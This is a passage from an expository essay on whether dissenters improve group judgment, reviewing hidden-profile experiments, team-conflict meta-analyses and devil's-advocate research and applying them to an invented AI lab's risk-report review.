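The second figure is remarkable because C's supporter knew no more than anyone else and couldn't prove that C was best. A majority vote would never have picked C with two people against it, yet about two thirds of these groups chose C. The statistical evidence for this effect is also strong (p = .001, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in about one in a thousand experiments if having a supporter of C made no difference).

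The evidence on mistaken dissenters is much weaker. Two of the 28 agreeing groups chose C, against 12 of the 46 groups with only mistaken preferences (p = .044, just under the usual cut-off of .05). If one more agreeing group had chosen C, p would have been about .11, which is not significant. Choosing one of the four options at random would be right 25% of the time, so mistaken disagreement raised groups from well below chance to about chance. The groups weren't guessing, since those that talked more about C were more likely to choose it, but about three in four of those with mistaken disagreement still got the answer wrong.

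The researchers could not assign people to groups fully at random. Three students rarely agree by chance when three candidates look equally good, so the researchers formed agreeing groups whenever they could. They also had to put C's supporters wherever enough of them turned up. A student who preferred C after seeing three good and three bad facts may have read the sheet differently from the others, or argued better, so some of the 62% could be due to the kind of person who preferred C. This matters less for mistaken dissent, because everyone in that comparison preferred one of the three wrong candidates.

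### Why disagreement helped

Two habits keep groups from solving hidden profiles. The first is early bargaining, in which members say which candidate they like, look for a choice they can all accept, and stop without going through the facts. In one of the agreeing groups, members found that they had the same favourite and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts.

The second is a biased exchange of facts. Part of the bias is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 40% of the time. A fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), because it is left out only if all three fail to mention it. In the real discussions, groups mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones. People also tend to bring up and repeat whatever supports the candidate they prefer. Both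 biases make the good facts about C less likely to come up, because only one member knows each of them and they count against that member's favourite.

Disagreement interferes with both habits. Members who prefer different candidates can't settle the matter by comparing favourites, so they have to give reasons, and an objection may make them more willing to listen to facts that don't support their own choice. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed the discussions to see whether this happened. Groups with some disagreement mentioned 71% of all the facts, compared with 54% for agreeing groups. The groups with disagreement also repeated each fact 2.3 times on average, rather than 1.1, and talked for 26 minutes, rather than 15. Afterwards, their members recalled nearly twice as many facts learned from one another.

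Groups that disagreed talked more about C in particular. Agreeing groups brought up 46% of the facts about C, disagreeing groups with no supporter of C brought up 58%, and groups with a supporter of C brought up 77%. Once the researchers accounted for how much each group talked about C, disagreement no longer predicted which groups got the answer right. This fits the idea that disagreement works by bringing out neglected facts, but it doesn't prove it, because a group that begins to suspect C is the best will also talk about C more.

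More discussion doesn't by itself improve a group's decisions. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information came up, rather than on how much the group discussed what everyone already knew. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which groups discussed more and decided no better. They think that a group has to become both more thorough and less biased toward shared information, and their disagreeing groups did both. On a scale where 0.5 means that a group repeats shared and unshared facts equally readily, and 1 means that it repeats only shared ones, agreeing groups scored 0.64 and disagreeing groups 0.54.

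These results support Nemeth's conclusion better than her explanation. She holds that a dissenter makes the majority think again, so majority members should become more open than the dissenter. In groups with one dissenter against two, the researchers found no difference between the dissenter and the majority. All three exchanged facts more fully than members of groups that agreed. The researchers suggest that two people may be too few to feel like a majority.

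People also tend to keep their first choice even when a discussion gives them every fact. They accept facts that support it at face value but examine facts that don't, so they find more faults in those. In one experiment in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) had students form a preference from partial information and then read the record of an invented discussion that contained every fact. By comparing these readers with real groups, Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that almost half of all groups would fail even if members exchanged everything they knew.

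Ines, who resigned from the invented lab, may have left a memo about the time limit in the tests. It would give her colleagues the missing fact, but those who already believed the 2% estimate would probably read it more critically than they had read their own draft.

### Weaker and contrary results

Stasser and Titus had already tested whether conflict helps, and found that groups did worse with it. In some of their four-person groups, all members received facts that favoured the same wrong candidate. In others, two members received facts favouring one wrong candidate and two received facts favouring another. The groups with conflicting facts chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the groups without conflict.

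This is weaker evidence against dissent than it seems. Stasser and Titus controlled which facts people received, but people didn't always form the intended preferences. According to a later recalculation that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite, at most 15 of 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences, so the experiment hardly tested disagreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided the problem by asking students for their preferences before forming the groups. They add that a group split into two opposing pairs may behave differently from a group with a lone dissenter. The 2006 experiment didn't test that comparison.

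In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) had groups of three choose among three candidates for a professorship. None of the groups whose members all agreed chose the best one. Only 5% of the groups with a lone dissenter did, compared with 50% of those in which each member preferred a different candidate. Lone dissenters led their groups to consider more unshared facts, but this hardly improved the decisions.

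The 50% is hard to interpret. If three people each prefer a different one of three candidates, one of them must prefer the right one, so the success may be due to that person and not to the disagreement. The pilot case has a fourth candidate so that all three members can disagree and all be wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the 5% was so low because the professorship case was harder. The best candidate's lead was smaller there, so a group had to share more of the facts to see who was best, and a lone dissenter may not have prompted enough discussion. They thought of this explanation after seeing both results. If it's right, a lone critic at a lab may also prompt too little discussion, because the evidence about a model's danger rarely points as clearly one way as seven good facts against three bad ones.

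Two later experiments give further reason for caution. In *Quality of group decisions by board members* (2021), Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues adapted the pilot task for 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight (19%) chose the best of the three candidates, which is no better than students usually do. In 35 groups, at least two of the three members began with the same favourite, and 29 of those groups chose it. The groups were fairly confident in their choices, but the more confident groups were not right more often.

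In the other seven groups, all three members began with different favourites, so one of them must have favoured the best candidate, but none of the seven groups chose that person. If such groups succeeded half the time, as they did in the professorship experiment, all seven would fail less than 1% of the time.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, ran a similar task online with 138 groups of three strangers. They gave each member facts that favoured a different candidate, so the members had reason to disagree and one of them had facts favouring the best candidate. Without a facilitator, 33% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, and groups mentioned on average fewer than two of the six private facts about that candidate. With an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against a hasty consensus,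 57% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, although the facilitator didn't know which one it was.

When all three members disagreed and one of them favored the right choice, groups succeeded 59% of the time in the pilot experiment, 50% in the professorship experiment, 33% online and never among the board members. Time and instructions may explain much of this variation. In the pilot experiment, groups that split three ways with one member supporting C took 28 minutes on average to decide, and their members knew that they held different facts. The board members had at most 15 minutes, most of their groups took less than 12, and nobody told them explicitly that their facts differed. Disagreement probably helps groups that have time to argue and know that their members hold different facts, but it seems to do little for groups that want to finish quickly.

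### When a correct minority can win

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model mathematically why the same disagreement may save one group from error but not another. Team members choose between a right and a wrong answer, and in each round they see some of the others' answers. A member who privately disagrees with the majority hides her view and repeats the majority's answer with probability *c*. If she does, she comes to believe that answer with probability *a*. If she instead says what she thinks, the open disagreement leads members to reconsider, and *γ* is the net rate at which reconsidering moves them towards the right answer.

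Suppose nearly everybody is wrong. In each round, the small share of members who believe the right answer is multiplied by

1 + (1 − *c*)*γ* − *ca*.

The middle term is what the correct minority gains from speaking, and the last is what it loses when its members give in and change their minds. The minority grows only if the gain is larger than the loss, which is the case when *c* is below a critical value:

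*c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the critical value is about 0.55. A minority grows by 27% a round if its members hide their views 30% of the time, but shrinks by 17% a round and eventually disappears if they hide them 70% of the time. Two groups with the same number of dissenters can end up with opposite answers because people in one of them speak a little less often.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on teams of AI systems, not people, using hidden profile tasks and others. The more often the systems gave the majority's answer in public after giving a different one in private, the less the teams gained from discussion. When the researchers forced the systems to go along with the majority every time, the gain almost vanished. Preventing them from going along helped only one of the four systems, because the other three already gave the same answers in public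 and in private. These results are weak evidence of how often people keep quiet.

The formula is still useful for people because it makes explicit the assumption that *γ* is above zero, meaning that people who reconsider end up right more often than wrong. If the evidence is so unclear that they are equally likely to end up right or wrong, *γ* and the critical value are both zero. An outnumbered critic who is right then can't expect to win by speaking up, however frank everyone is.

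### How far this carries over to a lab

The people who choose pilots in these experiments differ from those who draft a risk report. Some differences make dissent look more valuable than it would be at a lab, and others make it look less valuable.

The most important limitation of the pilot experiment is that it had no condition in which a mistaken dissenter faced a correct majority. The researchers set up every agreeing group to agree on a wrong candidate, so a dissenter could hardly make the decision worse. At a lab, the majority will often be right, and a mistaken critic may then talk it out of a good estimate.

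Suppose that a lab's reviewers are wrong one time in five when they all agree, and that a mistaken dissenter helps them as much as one helped the students, so that 19 more of every 100 wrong groups find the right answer. The dissenter would then add roughly 4 correct judgments in every 100 (0.2 × 0.19). But the reviewers were already right in 80 of the 100, and if the dissenter talks them out of just 5% of those correct judgments, the gain is gone. So the finding that even mistaken dissent can help applies to groups that are already wrong, and a lab can't tell from the inside whether it is one of them. The argument for a critic who is often right is much safer, because whenever a dissenter is right, the majority is wrong.

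The students also knew that there was a correct answer and that they could find it by combining their facts. Once enough facts in C's favor had come out, C's supporter could count them. Counting facts about a new model can't produce an estimate like 8%. Two careful people may know all the same test results and still disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, in which case *γ* may be small. This makes dissent less useful at a lab than in the experiments, at least for the final estimate. But many disputes on the way to that estimate are more like the pilot case. For example, colleagues can rerun the test to find out whether the testers gave the model enough time for each attempt.

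The experiments are probably also too optimistic because they leave out rank. The students were equals with no careers to protect, and their only reward for picking the best pilot was a chance to win a music voucher. A safety researcher may have to object to a draft that her manager has already praised. The students also had to decide unanimously, so two members couldn't outvote the third and had to persuade the dissenter or keep talking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such power to hold up a decision. Without the unanimity rule, many pairs who favored a wrong pilot might have overruled the third member in the first few minutes.

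Most of the participants were strangers, and it is less clear what difference that makes. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When some members held clues that the others lacked, groups with at least two people who knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew. Colleagues at a lab may therefore need a dissenter less than strangers do, but Coffeng and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who knew one another shared less information.

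Familiarity also affects how a group takes an objection. In *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor (2017) followed 92 student groups that worked together for a semester and then drew a map of what they had learned. Groups with more dissent tended to draw richer maps if their members felt at least moderately accepted by the others, but dissent made no clear difference in the least accepting groups. A rich map isn't necessarily accurate, and the students reported the level of dissent themselves. Groups with more dissent also tended to be less accepting, so a critic may gradually lose the goodwill that makes her colleagues listen, which isn't a problem among strangers who meet for half an hour.

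A lab review also involves more people and more written material than these experiments did. Larger groups discuss for longer but spend more of the discussion on what everyone knows. In the earlier calculation, where each member mentions a known fact 40% of the time, a fact known to all comes up in 98% of discussions among eight people, while a fact known to only one still comes up in 40%. Someone who insists on the neglected fact is therefore more valuable in a larger group. Written drafts should reduce the number of facts lost for lack of a dissenter, because a reviewer can look up the test results, whereas the students had to argue from memory after handing in their sheets. But many of Faulmüller's readers kept to their first choice even though they too had every fact on paper.

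Finally, the experiments leave out the facts a lab loses when a critic resigns or is dismissed. The agreeing groups in the pilot experiment lacked a dissenter, but their three members together still held all 40 facts. Nobody has run that experiment with a member missing, but the table of facts shows what the remaining members would know. Two members would together hold five good and three bad facts about C, and four good and four bad facts about each of the other candidates. C would still be the best choice, but its lead, counted as good facts minus bad ones, would fall from six to two. If a second member left, the one who remained would see C two points behind.

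In this respect the experiments understate what a lab loses. Unless Ines left a memo, the drafting group could have a fully open discussion without her and still not learn about the time limit, because nobody in the room knows about it.

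## Whether disagreement helps working teams

Most of the evidence on disagreement at work comes from questionnaires that ask team members how much they disagree. Researchers then check whether teams that disagree more perform better or worse. These studies provide the strongest evidence against the value of dissent. Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025), in *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, pooled 268 samples of teams and found that teams with more conflict performed worse on average, even when the conflict was about the work.

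Researchers distinguish four kinds of conflict in teams. Task conflict is disagreement about the content of the work, such as whether a test gave a model enough time. Relationship conflict is personal friction. Process conflict is about how to do the work and who should do what, and status conflict is about who ranks above whom.

| Kind of conflict | Samples | Average correlation with performance (ρ) | 95% interval | 80% range across settings |
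|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 211 | −.09 | −.14 to −.04 | −.48 to .30 |
| Relationship | 204 | −.28 | −.32 to −.24 | −.61 to .05 |
| Process | 40 | −.33 | −.41 to −.24 | −.61 to −.04 |
| Status | 15 | −.38 | −.50 to −.26 | −.61 to −.15 |

### What the numbers mean

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that how much a team argues doesn't help predict how well it performs. If conflict and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −.09 means that about 47 of every 100 teams with above-average task conflict perform better than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. A manager with a dozen teams would never notice that difference, but she might notice the differences for personal conflict, where the figure is 41, and status conflict, where it is 38.

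The 95% interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average, while the 80% range shows how much the correlation varies between settings. At the bottom of the 80% range for task conflict, only 34 of the 100 argumentative teams do better than the typical team, and at the top 60 do. If the settings also follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in almost four settings out of ten. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular team, including one that drafts risk reports.

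The average correlation has also changed between reviews. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) put it at −.23, using 25 samples. It rose to −.01 when de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, added more than 80 newer studies, and textbook writers could again say that arguing about the work does no harm. Yuan and colleagues now put it at −.09. They followed the 2012 methods closely, so they attribute the latest change to the new evidence. None of the three estimates falls within the 95% interval of another. When a correlation differs this much between settings, its average depends heavily on which settings researchers have studied.

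Even the pattern across tasks has reversed. De Dreu and Weingart found that conflict went with worse results mainly in complex work, such as making decisions. In the newer data, task conflict has the most negative relation with performance in production and service teams (−.30), which rely on routine coordination, and no clear relation in decision-making teams (−.07) or project teams (−.02). Drafting a risk report is much more like decision-making or project work.

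*The Myth of Productive Conflict*, an article from UIC Business at Yuan's university, presents the study as evidence that all four kinds of conflict undermine what teams achieve. That claim is too strong for task conflict, because the average correlation is tiny and a correlation can't show that conflict caused the poorer results.

### Decision quality

The studies also measured performance in different ways. The largest group measured team effectiveness, or how well a team met its goals, and found a clearly negative correlation with task conflict (−.21, from 99 samples). The closest measure to risk judgment is decision quality. Yuan and colleagues report an average correlation of .19 between task conflict and decision quality, but it comes from only eight samples and has a 95% interval of −.29 to .67, so disagreement could go with much better decisions or noticeably worse ones.

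The evidence is stronger that task conflict has a more favourable relation with decision quality than with effectiveness (p < .01). This held after the researchers controlled for other differences between the studies. De Wit and colleagues had found a similar difference, although the two analyses share some studies. One possible explanation is that arguing slows a team down and annoys its members without making its conclusions worse.

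Only financial results and student teams' scores in simulation exercises measured performance without relying on anyone's opinion. Neither was clearly related to task conflict (.12 and −.04). The evidence against disagreement is therefore strongest for a team's general effectiveness, and weak or absent for the measures closest to a lab's problem.

### When an objection turns personal

Teams that argue about the work (task conflict) also tend to have personal friction. The average correlation between the two is .54, according to the *Online Appendix* to the 2025 study, but it ranges from weak in some samples to nearly perfect in others. The more strongly they are correlated, the more negative the relationship between task conflict and performance. In a sample where the two kinds of conflict are unrelated, the researchers' equation predicts a correlation of .07 between task conflict and performance,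 which is indistinguishable from zero. Where they correlate at .8, it predicts −.25. All three meta-analyses found this pattern, which makes it one of the more dependable results in the field.

There are two likely reasons. People who are already quarrelling may hear an objection as an attack and stop considering whether it is right, and handling both kinds of conflict at once may use up attention that the task needs. If Ines tells the drafting group that the tests were too short, Tomas, who ran them, can easily hear that he did his job badly, and he probably will if the two have been on bad terms for a few months.

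De Dreu and Beersma (2001) argue in *Minority influence in organizations* that people generally prefer to leave things as they are. A minority that wants change therefore has to push hard, so colleagues come to see its members as annoying and rebellious, and find their arguments easier to dismiss. A minority that defends the existing arrangement gets a better hearing. By this reasoning, a safety researcher should find it easier to argue for keeping a safeguard the lab already has than for adding the same safeguard to a release that is already scheduled.

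### Top managers who disagree about strategy

In the pilot experiment, disagreement brought out facts that groups would otherwise have neglected, but among executives it seems to do the opposite. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined data from 78 articles on top managers who disagreed about what their firm's strategy should be. Managers who disagreed more tended to have worse relationships and to exchange, discuss and integrate less information.

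Rice Business' *When Conflict Leads to Worse Outcomes*, an article with comments by van Knippenberg, gives the example of a marketing director who is less likely to pass on what she knows about customers when she is at odds with the director of operations. It adds that decisions and company performance suffered too. Almost all of the articles had predicted that dissent would help, so it is hard to attribute the result to the researchers' hopes.

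This is a more serious problem for Nemeth's view than the small average for task conflict, because it concerns how dissent is supposed to work. But Samba and colleagues used path analysis, which assumes a causal chain and estimates the strength of each link from the correlations among several factors. The method doesn't establish that dissent leads to silence. Two directors who have stopped talking will see different information, and may disagree about strategy as a result.

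Strategy also differs from a risk estimate. Samba and colleagues point out that managers may each favour the goals that suit their own values. No test will show which goals the firm ought to have, whereas Ines and Tomas can check a risk estimate by rerunning the evaluation with more time.

Many critics at AI labs disagree in both ways. A researcher may think that the cybersecurity test is flawed and also that her company should not be building the model. The second opinion is the kind of strategic dissent that Samba and colleagues studied. If her colleagues respond to it as executives seem to, they will tell her less about the test, which will make her objections to it weaker. A lab could therefore lose much of a critic's value while she still works there.

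### Dissent in teams that share decisions

De Dreu, who produced the most negative of the three estimates with Weingart, had earlier found that dissent goes with better results under some conditions. In *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (2001), he and Michael West studied two sets of working teams, asking about dissent by a minority rather than conflict in general. Teams with more minority dissent produced more innovations, but only when members took a large part in the team's decisions. De Dreu and West conclude that dissent makes people think more widely and that participation leads the team to act on the resulting ideas.

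An innovation can be a mistake, so this isn't evidence that dissenters make estimates more accurate. The condition that team members take part in decisions seems more relevant to a lab than the effect on innovation. Anthropic asks its staff to comment on draft risk reports, but two officers approve them, and commenting is a smaller part in the decision than approving. If De Dreu and West are right, a lab that asks many people for objections but lets only a few decide will gain less from its critics than one that lets them take part in the decision.

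The teams may also have been better to begin with. De Dreu and Beersma describe a survey in which people were more willing to dissent if their team had reacted well to dissent before. A well-run team would then have more open disagreement and more innovations, even if neither caused the other. In the 2025 meta-analysis, task conflict had no clear relation with innovation across all teams (.05, with an interval from −.03 to .14). One would expect an average like that whether dissent helped only some teams or none.

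### Why field studies and experiments disagree

Much of the contradiction arises because researchers count different things as disagreement. Yuan and colleagues included only studies in which team members reported their own experience of conflict. In the pilot experiment, researchers arranged the disagreement themselves.

The most common questionnaire, developed by the management researcher Karen Jehn, asks about conflict and disagreement in general. A newer one, by Kristin Behfar and colleagues, asks about concrete behaviour such as debating and discussing. Teams that scored high on the newer questionnaire tended to perform better (ρ = .17, with an interval from .03 to .32). This fits the idea that teams benefit from arguing over evidence and suffer from a general atmosphere of conflict. But only 14 samples used the newer questionnaire, and the difference between the two questionnaires'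 results was no longer significant when Yuan and colleagues analysed the data in two other ways.

Averaging can also hide a lone dissenter. Shah, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Things are not always what they seem*, stress that members of a team often perceive its conflicts differently, and they consider conflicts that begin with one person. Suppose six people draft a report, and only Ines objects to it. When they rate the group's disagreement from 1 to 5, she answers 5 and the others answer 1. The average is 1.7, so a researcher would class the team as harmonious and would count a group that bickers mildly about everything as having much more conflict. A team's results may also depend on how its members handle disagreement, not just on how much they have. DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty (2013) centre their analysis on this distinction in *Moving Beyond Relationship and Task Conflict*.

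The timing of the measurements gives a rough check on whether poor performance comes before the arguing. Task conflict correlated with performance at −.13 when researchers measured both at the same time, and at −.02 when they measured performance later. The correlation was −.24 when members rated performance themselves and −.06 with other measures, perhaps because people who have had a bad year remember more quarrels and also think the team did badly.

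The difference in timing disappeared once Yuan and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, so it may reflect something else about those teams. The difference between ratings remained. The link between personal conflict and poor performance held up much better on both checks. The correlation was −.25 both when researchers measured performance later and when members did not rate themselves. These results give good reason to believe that personal friction damages teams, but much less reason to believe that disagreement about the work does.

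### Good performance and accuracy about rare harms

A team can perform well by ordinary standards and still be dangerously wrong about rare events. Suppose two groups review the same 20 models, one of which has a flaw that could cause a disaster. The first group rarely argues and approves all 20 on time. The second argues for weeks, catches the flaw, and also holds back three safe models. The first group was right about 19 models and the second about 17. If the flaw hasn't caused an accident by the end of the year, the first group will appear to have been right about all 20, and a manager rating both groups then will prefer it.

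If releasing the flawed model does 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the quiet group's mistake does 100 units of harm and the other group's three mistakes do 3 in total. On these invented numbers, the group with the lower rating did far better at limiting harm.

The example assumes that arguing exposes the flaw, but field studies have not shown that it does. The six kinds of performance in the 2025 meta-analysis are effectiveness, decision quality, financial results, innovation, student grades and simulation scores. None of them measures how accurately a team estimated the probability of a rare harm, so these studies can't show whether dissent makes such estimates better or worse.

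### What remains of the objection

The general record of working teams doesn't support the view that critics improve a lab's judgment. At best, it suggests that task conflict does little harm on average and may help where people debate the evidence and stay on good terms. Support for the view has to come from the experiments, in which strangers argued once, for half an hour. Yuan and colleagues conclude that good kinds of conflict may be hard to find, and that organisations should probably aim to limit the damage conflict does.

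Good evidence shows that personal friction harms teams, and weaker evidence suggests that conflict over process and status does too. This is awkward for safety staff, because some of their most natural demands concern process and status. A researcher who says that a test was too short is disagreeing about the task. If she says that her team should run the test, or that the lab should not release a model without her team's approval, she is arguing about who does what and who outranks whom. She may be right, and the lab may need to have that argument, but it will probably damage goodwill more than the one about the test.

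Dissent may harm team performance most where it is rare. In samples where teams reported little task conflict, more conflict tended to go with poorer performance, and the relation began to improve only when average conflict exceeded about 2.3 on a five-point scale. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people who seldom disagree treat an objection as a threat, while people used to disagreement have learned to work through it. The pattern weakened when they controlled for other features of the studies. If the pattern is real, each critic who leaves a lab could make the remaining staff less receptive to the next objection.

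None of this shows that a lab should get rid of its critics. The meta-analyses compare teams that report more conflict with teams that report less, and don't test what happens when a manager removes the person who objects. Dismissing Ines would lower the drafting group's conflict score, but nobody left in the group would know about the time limit. Yuan and colleagues advise managers to step in early when a disagreement about the work starts to turn personal and help people work through it, which a lab can do only while the critic is still there.

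## Whether an assigned critic can replace a real one

After Ines resigns, her lab can ask Tomas to argue that the risk estimate is too low. This takes little effort, and a manager can pick someone tactful. The Catholic Church used this technique from 1587 until 1983, appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint, and business schools later taught it to executives.

Whether Tomas can replace Ines depends on what she contributed. If it was her arguments, he may be able to find and present them just as well. But he can't replace her if her colleagues reconsidered because they could see that she believed what she was saying.

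### The two experiments of 2001

Nemeth tried to separate a dissenter's arguments from the belief behind them in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four considered a personal injury case and chose how much compensation the victim should get for pain and suffering. The eight options rose in steps of $75,000, and the highest was more than $525,000. Nemeth knew from pretests that people would choose a low figure, and everyone chose less than $150,000.

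The four sat at one table, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. In fact the researchers had written all the messages in advance, so each participant was reading a script while believing that it came from the other three. On the first ballot, she learned that two of them agreed with her. The third, person B, differed between conditions:

- B also wanted low compensation, so nobody dissented.
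- B argued for high compensation and seemed to mean it.
- B argued for high compensation in exactly the same words, but the participant knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the position they already held. Nemeth concludes that they were persuading themselves they had been right.

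One objection is that the devil's advocate might have done better if people had known what she really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by having groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds. In every group with a dissenter, the researchers' accomplice typed the same scripted objections. In one condition she appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate, and participants either didn't know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with her own argument, or knew she agreed with it.

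The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. It made no difference whether people knew the advocate's opinion or what it was. The experimenter's request removed the benefit even when everyone knew that the advocate believed her own arguments.

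A well-meaning manager could make the same mistake. Suppose Ines tells her manager privately that 2% is too low. The manager wants the group to hear this, and so opens the review by asking her to play devil's advocate. Based on these results, her colleagues would take her less seriously than if she had spoken up on her own.

Neither experiment measured whether anyone made a better decision. There is no correct amount of compensation for pain, so we can't tell whether people who thought about both sides reached a fairer figure. Nemeth says that the devil's advocate fails to stimulate "the kinds of thinking that lead to good decision-making", but the experiments show only that people's thinking differed. Her article reports the direction of the differences but not their size. She had also doubted the technique for years before she tested it.

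The "sincere" dissenter was also staged, using a script in the first experiment and an accomplice in the second, so participants were responding to a belief they only assumed she held. This was a sensible way to keep the arguments identical, but it removed most of what distinguishes a real critic from a stand-in. A real critic chooses her own arguments, can answer questions about them, and may know something that nobody else does. The experiments also couldn't show what a devil's advocate might find by working hard at the task. The contrary memo that Nemeth praised in her interview with Schlitz takes several days to write, and that effort may matter more than whether the writer believes the conclusion.

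There is also a reason to listen to a sincere critic that doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose that one risk report in five has a serious flaw, and that Ines objects to 80% of the flawed reports and 20% of the sound ones. When she objects, the chance that the report is flawed rises from 20% to 50%, before anybody has heard her reasons:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

A devil's advocate objects to every report because that is the job, so his objection alone leaves the chance at 20%, and his colleagues can learn only from his arguments. This can't fully explain the second experiment, because everyone knew that one of the devil's advocates believed what she was arguing. Her opinion should have counted for as much as the sincere dissenter's. Nemeth suggests that playing a role doesn't show courage, and that people don't try to change the mind of someone who is acting.

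### When the disagreement is real

Two German experiments used people who actually disagreed. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They asked each person for a preferred option, then formed groups of three in which either everyone agreed or one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. This gave four conditions, with about 17 of the 67 groups in each.

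Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, as if the drafting group at the lab asked to see only the test logs in which the model had failed. In the study, genuine disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. This seems to be partly because people who discover that a colleague disagrees become less sure of themselves, which gives them more reason to look at evidence for the other side.

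This result supports Nemeth's finding, using working adults and a more practical measure. A group that looks only for support is unlikely to find out that it is wrong. But the dissenters in these groups differed from devil's advocates in more than sincerity, since they had reached their own conclusions and could give their own reasons. The experiment therefore compares real disagreement as a whole with assigned disagreement. That is closer to the choice a lab faces, but it makes it harder to tell why real disagreement works better.

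Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Escalation of commitment means staying with a losing course of action or putting even more into it. For example, a lab might stick with a monitoring system that keeps failing because it has already spent a year building it. The researchers again formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and assigned a devil's advocate to some groups of each kind. Escalation fell in the groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate.

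If that result holds more widely, assigned critics help most where real ones are already present. Perhaps the formal role gives a dissenter's doubts a place in the discussion, so the majority can't skip over them. A lab that appointed a devil's advocate because its critics had left would then have the procedure without the disagreement that makes it useful. But staying with a losing option isn't always a mistake, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups that switched were being rational.

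### The evidence for devil's advocates

Management researchers had been testing devil's advocates since the 1970s, with mostly favorable results. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues compared groups that decided on a business strategy by consensus, with a devil's advocate, or through dialectical inquiry, in which one side presents a full counterproposal as well as criticism. Both kinds of structured argument led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together.

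Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups that argued made significantly better recommendations than the average of what their members produced alone. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than their members' average, so meeting as a group had added little.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports a later experiment with groups that met in person or by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than those that used dialectical inquiry or relied on the expert. Groups that communicated by computer also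 considered more alternatives than those that met in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. This is mildly encouraging for a lab whose staff comment on drafts in writing.

These experiments used business cases, where a recommendation counted as better if judges rated it more highly. Hidden profiles are a stricter test because they have a right answer. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave some groups a devil's advocate and let others discuss freely. The groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions. This is the best evidence against the view that assigned critics merely entrench the majority. The first choice in a hidden profile is usually wrong, so if the groups with a devil's advocate had only defended theirs more fiercely, they should have done no better than the others.

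Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the profile is harder to uncover, and they recommend using a devil's advocate only in teams already used to constructive criticism. Their groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, even though, as Nemeth notes, people like devil's advocates because they hope to get the benefits of dissent without the ill feeling.

The two bodies of research contradict each other less than they appear to, because they compare the devil's advocate with different things. Suppose that out of 100 flawed risk reports, a group with no critic catches 20, a group with a devil's advocate catches 35, and a group with a real critic catches 50. Schwenk would compare 35 with 20 and recommend the technique, while Nemeth would compare 35 with 50 and advise against relying on it. Both would be right, because a lab that has never had a critic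 would gain by appointing one, but a lab that replaced Ines, a real critic, with Tomas as devil's advocate would catch 15 fewer flawed reports than before.

Those figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Nobody in this line of work seems to have compared all three kinds of group on a problem with a known answer, though doing so would be fairly cheap. Nemeth's first experiment included all three, but its problem had no right answer. Waddell and colleagues used a problem that had one, but they had no real dissenters for comparison.

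In the pilot experiment described earlier, groups did far better when the dissenter favoured the right candidate than when every preference in the group was mistaken. This hints that an assigned critic's value may depend on being right, which a lab can't ensure by telling someone to disagree. Unless Tomas investigates for himself, he will resemble a mistaken dissenter more than a correct one.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

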